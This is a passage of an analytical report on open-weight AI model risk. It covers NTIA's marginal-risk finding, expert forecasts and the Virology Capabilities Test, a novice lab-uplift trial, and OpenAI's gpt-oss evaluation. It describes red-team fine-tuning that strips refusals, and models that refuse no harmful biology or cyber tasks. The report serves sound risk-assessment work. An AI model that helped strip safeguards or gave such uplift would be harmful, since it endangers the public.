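The rest of the plan seems to have lapsed. No US agency is known to have published risk files with thresholds and responses, or rules on which open-weight models need testing before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices they propose for such models, and most met none.

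### Could the finding have been wrong?

Some of NTIA's statements described the world in 2024, so people can grade them. Its staff wrote that no current models, open or closed, "offer uplift on these tasks" beyond what the internet provides, referring to work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That was too strong, because the RAND and OpenAI studies of early 2024 could not rule out moderate help. On the same page, the staff accurately wrote that the comparison with search engines and closed models "remains unclear".

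NTIA did better in treating closed models as a good guide to what open ones would do later. This would have proved wrong if open-weight models had stalled or if one had gained a dangerous ability first, but CAISI's results so far support it. NTIA's own estimate of the lag, "months or years", was too vague to score, but some commenters were more specific. Unlearn.AI, a technology company, estimated six months to a year, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, about a year and a half. Meta thought that nobody could give a general figure. CAISI's 2026 figures of six to eight months show that the lag can be measured, but not which estimate was right for 2024.

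The main finding is harder to grade because one of its two parts was bound to be true. That part was that the evidence did not show restrictions "will never be appropriate", which no study could show, because none can cover every future model. A solid trial in 2024 showing that an open-weight model greatly helped would-be attackers would have refuted the other part, that the evidence did not show restrictions to be warranted, but no such trial was public.

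But NTIA never specified how much evidence would be enough. The word "definitively" suggests a great deal, and elsewhere the agency wrote that restrictions should require "significant evidence of risk". It asked for no similar evidence of safety before a release, so its rule favours release when the evidence is thin in both directions. Someone who believes that a 5% chance of catastrophe justifies restrictions could accept every fact in the study and still reject its advice, and no later event would show whether that person or NTIA had the right standard of proof.

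The commitment to act if risks grew cannot be graded. NTIA advised the government to "consider" intervening when indicators reached their thresholds, but there were no thresholds, and a government that considered intervening and did nothing would have followed the advice. The advice also came from only one agency and went to an administration that left office less than six months later.

### The case for keeping options open

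The best defence of NTIA is that it was giving advice under uncertainty, and good advice doesn't have to be a testable prediction. In 2024 the open-weight models were fairly weak and the controlled studies had found little. A ban would certainly have had drawbacks, and its benefits were doubtful. As NTIA argued, it would also have stopped some of the research that could show whether a ban was needed.

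Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, which is normally a reason to restrict first and relax later. NTIA's case for waiting depends on open-weight models lagging behind closed ones. If dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, the government can allow the release of today's weaker models, monitor the closed ones, and still impose restrictions before anyone releases the weights of an equally capable model.

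This is a good argument, but it only works if officials test closed models, decide in advance which results are too dangerous, and act before the lag runs out. CAISI tests closed models, but nobody has publicly decided which results would be too dangerous in an open-weight model. Nine months passed between Biden's order and NTIA's study, longer than either lag that CAISI measured in 2026, and the study only gave advice.

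Waiting has also become riskier because the option NTIA wanted to preserve, restricting weights later, is less useful than it was in 2024. NTIA warned that the risks would persist if other countries did not restrict weights too. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from a Beijing company, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. A US ban on publishing weights would not have stopped its release.

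## Expert forecasts tied to a virology test and a laboratory trial

NTIA's monitoring plan listed indicators for officials to watch but gave no numbers that would trigger action. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, came closer to supplying such numbers. It asked specialists when they expected AI models to reach particular results and how much more likely a deadly epidemic would become if models reached them. Models had already reached one of those results, years earlier than forecast. FRI then surveyed forecasters about a trial that measured whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work, and the models did worse than forecast.

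### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a written exam on how to carry out and troubleshoot virus experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped write the test's 322 questions. Many come from problems the virologists met in their own experiments, and many include an image. SecureBio says the test covers methods that people could misuse but leaves out overtly hazardous material. A high score therefore shows that a model has skills that would help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, but not that it can plan an attack.

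Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000, so even good scores look low. eWeek reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, a closed model, scored 43.8%. On questions from the experts' own specialities, o3 beat 94% of the experts.

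Two models that OpenAI released in 2024 had already beaten most of the experts. AI Frontiers reported that GPT-4o outscored 53% of them and o1 outscored 89%. The public learned of this ability up to a year late because nobody had built a test that could detect it. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models on the text-only questions and found that the top score rose more than four-fold between November 2022 and April 2025.

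Developers rely heavily on tests like this one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed their published evaluations of biological risk and found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The VCT was among the three most common.

### The 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The main question, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was how likely people are to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 in 2028. FRI then asked how the answer would change in thirteen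 scenarios about AI capabilities, including one in which AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Participants were to suppose that models achieved the results in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRI's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Assumption | Median expert's chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
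| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths in the year, since only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people count.

These predictions are excellent by the standards of this dispute because they have a named test, a date and a probability. But the probabilities are not very reliable. The median expert thought an epidemic was slightly more likely if a written exam produced a high mark than if half of all non-experts could make live influenza virus. That is hard to defend, because being able to make the virus is much closer to an attack. People struggle to think consistently about chances near 1%, and a median can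 combine answers that differ by a factor of a hundred.

The two VCT figures also limit how likely a forecaster can have thought the scenario was. Her overall risk can't be smaller than the part of it that runs through the scenario:

P(epidemic) ≥ P(scenario) × P(epidemic given scenario)

0.3% ≥ P(scenario) × 1.5%, and so P(scenario) ≤ 20%

Anyone who gave both median answers must have thought there was at most a one in five chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. This is consistent with the direct answers, in which most participants did not expect a match until after 2030.

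FRI and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists and compared their results with those of AI models. They found that o3 had matched a top-performing team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most forecasters expected. Some of the error may have come from misjudging how well the virologists would do rather than the pace of AI progress, because nobody had yet measured a team's performance when the forecasters answered.

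### The scenario with closed weights

The 0.4% in the last row of the table is the figure most relevant to open weights. FRI asked the experts to imagine two measures. The first required frontier models to be closed and added protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its refusals. The second required companies in major economies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. With both in place, the experts' median estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to their initial estimate.

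This gives some support to people who want to restrict weights, though less than it might seem. The experts judged closed weights and jailbreak protection together, so their answers don't show how much of the fall they credited to closing the weights. DNA checks also work whichever model an attacker has used, so supporters of open weights can cite the same forecast as a reason to regulate DNA companies. No major economy requires frontier models to be closed, and unless one does by 2028, the 0.4% forecast will be void in de Finetti's sense.

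### When open-weight models reached the same score

Nobody appears to have published when an open-weight model first matched o3 on the same questions, but other scores narrow down the date. According to eWeek, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% in April 2025, about five points below o3 and one point above Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1 cannot read images, so its score probably covers only the text questions and may not be comparable with the other two.

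Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes Reflection's tests of 13 open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions in a version of the VCT that SecureBio revised in July 2026. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions.

| Open-weight model | Text-only score | Multiple of the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 2.7 |
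| Inkling 1T | 55.5% | 2.6 |
| Beam | 52% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 2.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 2.4 |

These scores cannot be compared directly with o3's 43.8% because the questions differ. The last column allows a fairer comparison, since Justen found that o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists, and all five models in the table beat that ratio. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, so an open-weight model had caught up with o3 by then at the latest, fifteen months after the finding about o3. It may have happened much earlier, because Reflection tested few models from 2025.

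Closed models had improved in the meantime. In April 2026 SecureBio gave the full test, with images, to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test.

The 1.5% forecast assumed that some AI model, open or closed, would match the virologists. But whether a model is open matters for safeguards. Reflection also gave the 13 open-weight models a set of high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. Three models refused more than 60% of them, and the other ten refused 35.9% or fewer. Reflection tested the models as released, before any user had tried to remove the refusals.

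### A trial in a real laboratory

A model that outscores virologists in an exam may still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench. One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), described this as the open question in early 2025. Active Site, a non-profit, set out to answer it that summer with a randomised trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest of its kind.

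The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The other 76 could use the internet, but with language models blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour class in using language models. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off for the trial, so in that respect the first group had the same kind of access as someone using an open-weight model of the same ability.

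Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. Staff gave them goals but no methods, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

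| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main measure, the group with language models did slightly worse. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with language models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. On the cell-growing task, the gain just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, though it met that standard among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions.

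Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model, which assumes that the tasks have something in common and that some participants are more skilled than others. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model, there is about an 85% chance that language models help at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered.

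The trial was too small for the success rates it produced. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but this does not show that there was none.

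People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. But for assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, mistakes that are hard for a novice to spot. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and four in ten of those with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

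The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the steps separately instead of carrying one virus through from start to finish. However, the models might be more helpful in practice than they were in the trial, because the participants were not practised at using them and had no specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

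### What forecasters expected from the trial

FRI asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before anyone outside the trial knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median answers. The last column below is one median divided by the other, a rough guide to how much help each group expected.

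| Group | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Virologists, who know this work best, made the least accurate forecasts of the success rates. They predicted that nearly a third of beginners would succeed with the internet alone. Superforecasters were the most accurate. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more here than subject knowledge, but admit that one noisy result can't prove it. The ranking reverses for forecasts of how much language models help. The virologists' predicted ratio of 1.3 is closest both to the trial's raw result and to the later estimate of 1.42.

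FRI also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters put it at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter at 1% or higher. Three months later FRI told them the trial results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

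A cut of a third is modest given that the models helped far less than expected in the trial, but it is reasonable. Nine successes provide little evidence, and the forecasters knew that models in 2028 would be better than those of 2025.

The forecasters also said in advance how a different result would change their estimates. FRI asked them to imagine a repeat in 2026 with newer models, in which 25% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. With that five-fold uplift, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 panel gave when told to assume that half of non-experts could make influenza virus.

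The 0.7% is hard to reconcile with the first round of answers. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the group with language models to succeed and still put the risk at 0.3%. A result of 25% should therefore not have surprised forecasters much or led them to more than double their risk estimate. The imagined internet group did worse than they had first expected, which makes the uplift five-fold instead of about two-fold, and this may partly explain the change. But some forecasters seem not to have connected their views on the trial with their views on the risk until FRI made them do so.

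A similar gap separates the two FRI surveys. In the first, the median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top virology team, a five-fold increase. FRI began work on the second survey in August 2025, months after o3's scores had come out, and the median risk was still 0.3%, even though the event was defined a little more broadly. The panels were different, and some members may not have heard about o3. Experts may also have found a match with expert virologists more alarming as a hypothetical than as a fact.

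### Trials with 2026 models

As of late 2026, nobody had published a repeat of the laboratory trial with that year's models. The forecasters in FRI's second survey expected little change. After learning the first result, they predicted that 7% of the group with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are specific enough to test. For example, a 25% success rate in a 2026 repeat would be far above the forecast.

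Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before it released Beam. Ten people without a science background used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. An expert scored the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

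Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That goes too far, because no group worked with only the internet, so the trial could compare the two models with each other but not with existing tools. The single score of 56 also matters more here than it would in most trials, since an attack needs only one capable person. On the other hand, the exercise was entirely on paper, and writing a good plan doesn't show that someone could make a virus. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

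Results on written tasks still look much better for the models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with a model's help beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, though the models working alone did better still. So a good deal of a model's ability is lost when a novice has to ask the questions and judge the answers, and Active Site's results suggest that more is lost when the novice has to do the work by hand.

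### What this means for the dispute over open weights

The VCT result shows the risk of relying on expert forecasts to justify waiting. Most of FRI's panel expected AI to match virologists on the test after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025. A government that had planned to decide on open weights when the experts expected the danger to arrive would have been more than five years late by this measure. An open-weight model reached the same level by July 2026.

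But the case for restriction also assumes that a model's knowledge gives its users ability, and the evidence for that is weak. AI Frontiers called VCT scores a "reasonable proxy" for useful skill in virology. It argued that public access to such models raises biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because skills once confined to a few hundred top virologists would be available to hundreds of millions of people. Active Site gave 77 people access to such models, and four of them completed the core tasks. A tenfold or greater increase in a novice's chance of success would be well outside the trial's intervals. AI Frontiers conceded that no freely available model could yet create and release a virus for a user with no expertise.

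Supporters of open release can fairly cite the trial as evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. But the trial doesn't rule out some help, since its estimates allow for a gain of up to 2.6 times. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who would need less help and who gained much more from models in Anthropic's written trials. The 1.5% forecast is for 2028, so a 2026 or 2027 without an epidemic would not count against it, and even a 2028 without one would do little to show whether 1.5% or 0.3% was the better forecast.

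Neither FRI's surveys nor Active Site's trial measured how much an open-weight model helps people in a laboratory, so any conclusion about open weights has to be drawn by analogy. By mid-2026 anybody could download a model that did at least as well on virology questions as o3, one of the models in the trial. Novices using today's open-weight models would therefore probably get roughly the help that Active Site measured, about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a wide margin on either side. They might get more, since these models have abilities that o3 lacked.

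## Marginal risk and the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss

NTIA based its 2024 study on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do. In August 2025 OpenAI used the same idea to justify releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, after estimating how dangerous a hostile user could make them.

### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk five months before NTIA's study appeared. The 25 authors included academics and staff of organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The comparison can be with existing technology, closed models or another relevant reference point. An analyst works through six steps for one threat at a time, as the authors did for these two:

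| Step | Using AI to find software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and the attackers | Hackers, from individuals to states | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Defenders use similar tools to fix flaws first | Websites remove some images |
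| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Several real cases, with models tailored to particular victims |
| 5. Judge how easily people can defend against it | Fairly easily, since AI also helps defenders | With difficulty, since the models run on ordinary devices |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools, and better models do not greatly favour attackers | People will keep misusing models that are already out |
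| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The method gave opposite results for the two threats, so it doesn't automatically favour openness. The low rating for software flaws depends on the assumptions in step 6, so it might not hold as models improve.

Supporters of open weights had good reason to like this approach. It replaces a general fear with a comparison that researchers can test, such as whether a particular model helps attackers more than a search engine does, and the result can go either way. It also leaves most of the work to the person alleging the danger, who has to name an attacker, describe the existing tools and show that the model helps more than they do.

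Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and judged six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. The 2023 Llama 2 event run by Gopal's team omitted four steps, including any account of the risk without open models. For biological weapons, Kapoor's team concluded that the research was too limited to measure the marginal risk, which is a weaker claim than saying the risk is low.

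They also acknowledged that the six steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. The steps do not compare the added risk with the benefits of release, and they cover only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### What OpenAI compared

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end chip. Because users can undo refusal training, OpenAI also built and tested harmful versions, which it did not release (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). These versions were meant to represent what a skilled attacker could produce with millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

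OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions for these tests:

- Could a hostile version reach the level that OpenAI calls "High"? In biology, a High model gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat.
- Would the release significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models?

The High level is a fixed line, whatever other models can do. Only the comparison with other open-weight models measures marginal risk.

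On biology, the hostile version of gpt-oss did about as well as o3, OpenAI's closed model, or slightly worse. OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. Wallace and colleagues found that the hostile version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own four tests and lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

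Experts with doctorates provided another comparison:

| Biology test | Experts' score | AI models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Hostile gpt-oss was above the experts |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | All models were above the experts |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for an expert better than four-fifths of the others, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models were between the two |
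| Finding errors in published laboratory methods | 42% for the median expert | All models were below the expert |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% for an expert better than four-fifths of the others | All models were below the expert |

The models had extensive knowledge but were worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI gave this weakness as a reason for placing gpt-oss below High in biology.

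The open-weight rivals were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The hostile gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, usually by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on published methods. On unpublished methods, both the hostile and the ordinary gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. The models could not have memorised these methods, which were not online, so this result is probably the best evidence that gpt-oss added something beyond its rivals.

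The hostile version scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker working privately might manage that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention. Without hints, no model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network.

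OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the hostile versions did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They did not say how many points would count as significant, so another reader could accept all the scores and still disagree with that judgment.

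OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that the comparison with other open-weight models was unequal. It gave gpt-oss extra training and web browsing but tested the three other models without either. This made gpt-oss look more capable by comparison, so its marginal risk was probably smaller than the scores suggest. It also means that OpenAI did not measure the worst that somebody could do with the models already available.

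Outside reviewers from METR and SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent. It declined to use a stronger test set-up throughout because it expected little gain.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had published pre-release tests of hostile versions. They also thought it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

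### How the answer depends on the baseline

The marginal risk of gpt-oss could be almost nothing or quite noticeable, depending on the baseline:

| Baseline | What gpt-oss appeared to add | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Unknown | OpenAI did not test people with and without the model |
| o3 without refusals | Little or nothing | Real users of o3 face safeguards |
| R1-0528, the best open-weight model when SecureBio ran its tests | Three to five points on average | OpenAI did not give R1-0528 the same extra training |
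| All three open-weight rivals in August 2025 | Little on most tests, a clear lead on one | The same unequal treatment |
| Models expected soon | A head start of perhaps a few weeks | It relies on a forecast |

The best evidence on web search is indirect. Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant overall gain for novices. The models in the trial included o3, which scored about as well as the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss.

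The baseline changed during OpenAI's evaluation. OpenAI says it first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. The newer models were strong enough to support the conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same weights would have looked like a larger advance.

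Comparing a release with models expected soon makes its marginal risk look smaller still. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. If an equal model is about to appear anyway, a release only brings the danger forward:

added harm ≈ extra harm per month × months until an equal model would have appeared

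Suppose, for illustration, that a capability adds a 1.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe. Releasing it one month early then adds about 0.1%. A developer could use this reasoning to excuse nearly any release, because rivals publish new models so often. The argument also depends on a prediction about those rivals, who may be making the same prediction about the developer. If each releases because it expects the others to, all their predictions will be correct, even if none would have released first without that expectation.

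A common baseline would help, but one is hard to establish, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts that Zhang (2026) cites in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

### How the baseline drifts

In an invented example, a test gives models a danger score, and the highest score among open-weight models is 40. A developer may release a new model if it scores no more than 5 points above the highest score so far. Ten releases follow, each raising the highest score by 2 points.

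| Release | Danger score | Added to the previous best | Added to the original 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 46 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 56 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 60 | 2 | 20 |

None of the ten releases exceeds the 5-point limit, but together they raise the total by 20 points. Each release becomes the baseline for the next, so the developers could continue indefinitely.

Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning in the gpt-oss paper, writing that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk because a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or beyond without any obvious jump. Özcan and colleagues applied the objection to gpt-oss itself, describing OpenAI's approach as "based on a moving target" and lacking external oversight. Their criticism of the comparison with rivals is fair, but OpenAI also tested gpt-oss against the High level,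 which does not change when a rival publishes a model.

Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that only the difference a release makes can justify blocking it. In the example, suppose a regulator keeps the baseline at 40. Release 3 then fails because it adds 6 points. But people have already downloaded release 2, which scores 44, so blocking release 3 prevents only 2 points of danger, while users lose all the benefits of the new model.

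This is right about a single release, but a regulator usually writes one rule for all ten. A rule with the baseline fixed at 40 would stop the score at 44 instead of letting it reach 60, but only if every developer obeys. The three open-weight models in OpenAI's August 2025 comparison all came from Chinese companies, so a US rule could have stopped gpt-oss but not its rivals. The dispute about drift is therefore partly about whether any government, or group of governments, can control the whole series of releases.

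The example also assumes that danger rises steadily with the score. Suppose instead that attacks always fail with models that score below 55 and sometimes succeed with models above it. Release 8 would then make attacks possible, despite adding only 2 points. An analyst who followed Kapoor and colleagues properly would catch this, because their method concerns harm to society rather than test scores. But nobody knows where this threshold lies on a real test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only influence on marginal risk, and that other factors, such as ease of use, could also matter.

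A fixed line protects against drift better than a limit on each step, provided that developers set it below the point where attacks start to succeed and keep it there when a rival crosses it.

### Duties tied to the distance from the frontier

Some proposals from 2026 would have developers do more testing the closer their model comes to the best closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed version. Its contributors come from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models and so would have to follow the rules itself.

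| Open-weight model's ability | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with them | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-governance by the industry and its users |

Such a scale is practical because it concentrates effort on the few models that could add something new and spares small developers. DeepSeek's policy similarly applies its strictest treatment to models that match the leading closed ones.

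But this baseline also drifts. Suppose the best closed model in the invented example starts at 55 and also gains 2 points with each release. The open-weight models then stay 15 points behind, so their developers might never have to do more than the simplified tests, even as the open-weight score rises from 40 to 60.

Tse and colleagues partly guard against this. They recognise that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and want developers to review the release threshold regularly. They also keep absolute "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, and would suspend any release that crosses one. Because developers cannot monitor or withdraw released weights, they would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

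In August 2026, Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested it first. A delay like this gives defenders a head start, but two weeks is little time to repair much software.

### Comparing safeguards as well as capability

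SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested an earlier Z.AI model, GLM-5.2, in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the most capable models are not necessarily the ones that pose the most risk.

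CAISI (2026) was slightly kinder to GLM-5.2. It called the model's safeguards mixed, though it found that they allowed help with developing software exploits.

Refusals matter because attackers can use only the abilities they can get at. As an invented example, suppose a closed model can do 80% of harmful tasks but refuses 95% of requests, while an open-weight model can do 60% and refuses nothing. An attacker who simply asks will succeed on about 4% of tasks with the closed model and 60% with the open-weight one. The open-weight release therefore adds 56 percentage points to what the attacker can do, although a comparison of capability alone would show no increase because the closed model is better.

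A determined attacker may find ways around the closed model's refusals, which would shrink the gap. In its biology tests, OpenAI therefore compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse. This comparison is reasonable for the most skilled attackers, but it leaves out any protection that o3's safeguards gave against everyone else. Better refusals in GLM-5.2 would have slowed casual users but not anyone able to remove them, so its score of zero is more informative about the danger from unskilled users than from skilled ones.

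Refusals made almost no difference to OpenAI's cybersecurity comparison in 2025, because the public version of o3 that Wallace and colleagues used refused only 0.7% of the time on their cyber tests. A year later, Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to finish its test. These results come from different developers and tests, so they do not establish a trend. But if closed models are becoming harder to misuse while open-weight ones are not, the marginal risk of an open release compared with closed models is growing, even if open-weight models remain the same number of months behind.

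## How many months open models trail closed ones in cyber capability

NTIA's case for waiting depended on open-weight models trailing closed ones by long enough for people to prepare. The delay matters a great deal in cybersecurity because defenders can use it to fix software before attackers can download a model with the same skills. In 2026 the UK's AISI measured the delay, and several people forecast when an open-weight model would match Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced on 7 April.

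Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, that Mythos Preview was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The forecasts were in effect about how long this head start would last.

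### How AISI measures the lag

AISI gives an open-weight model the same tests as a series of closed ones, finds the closed model with the most similar results, and counts the months between the two releases.

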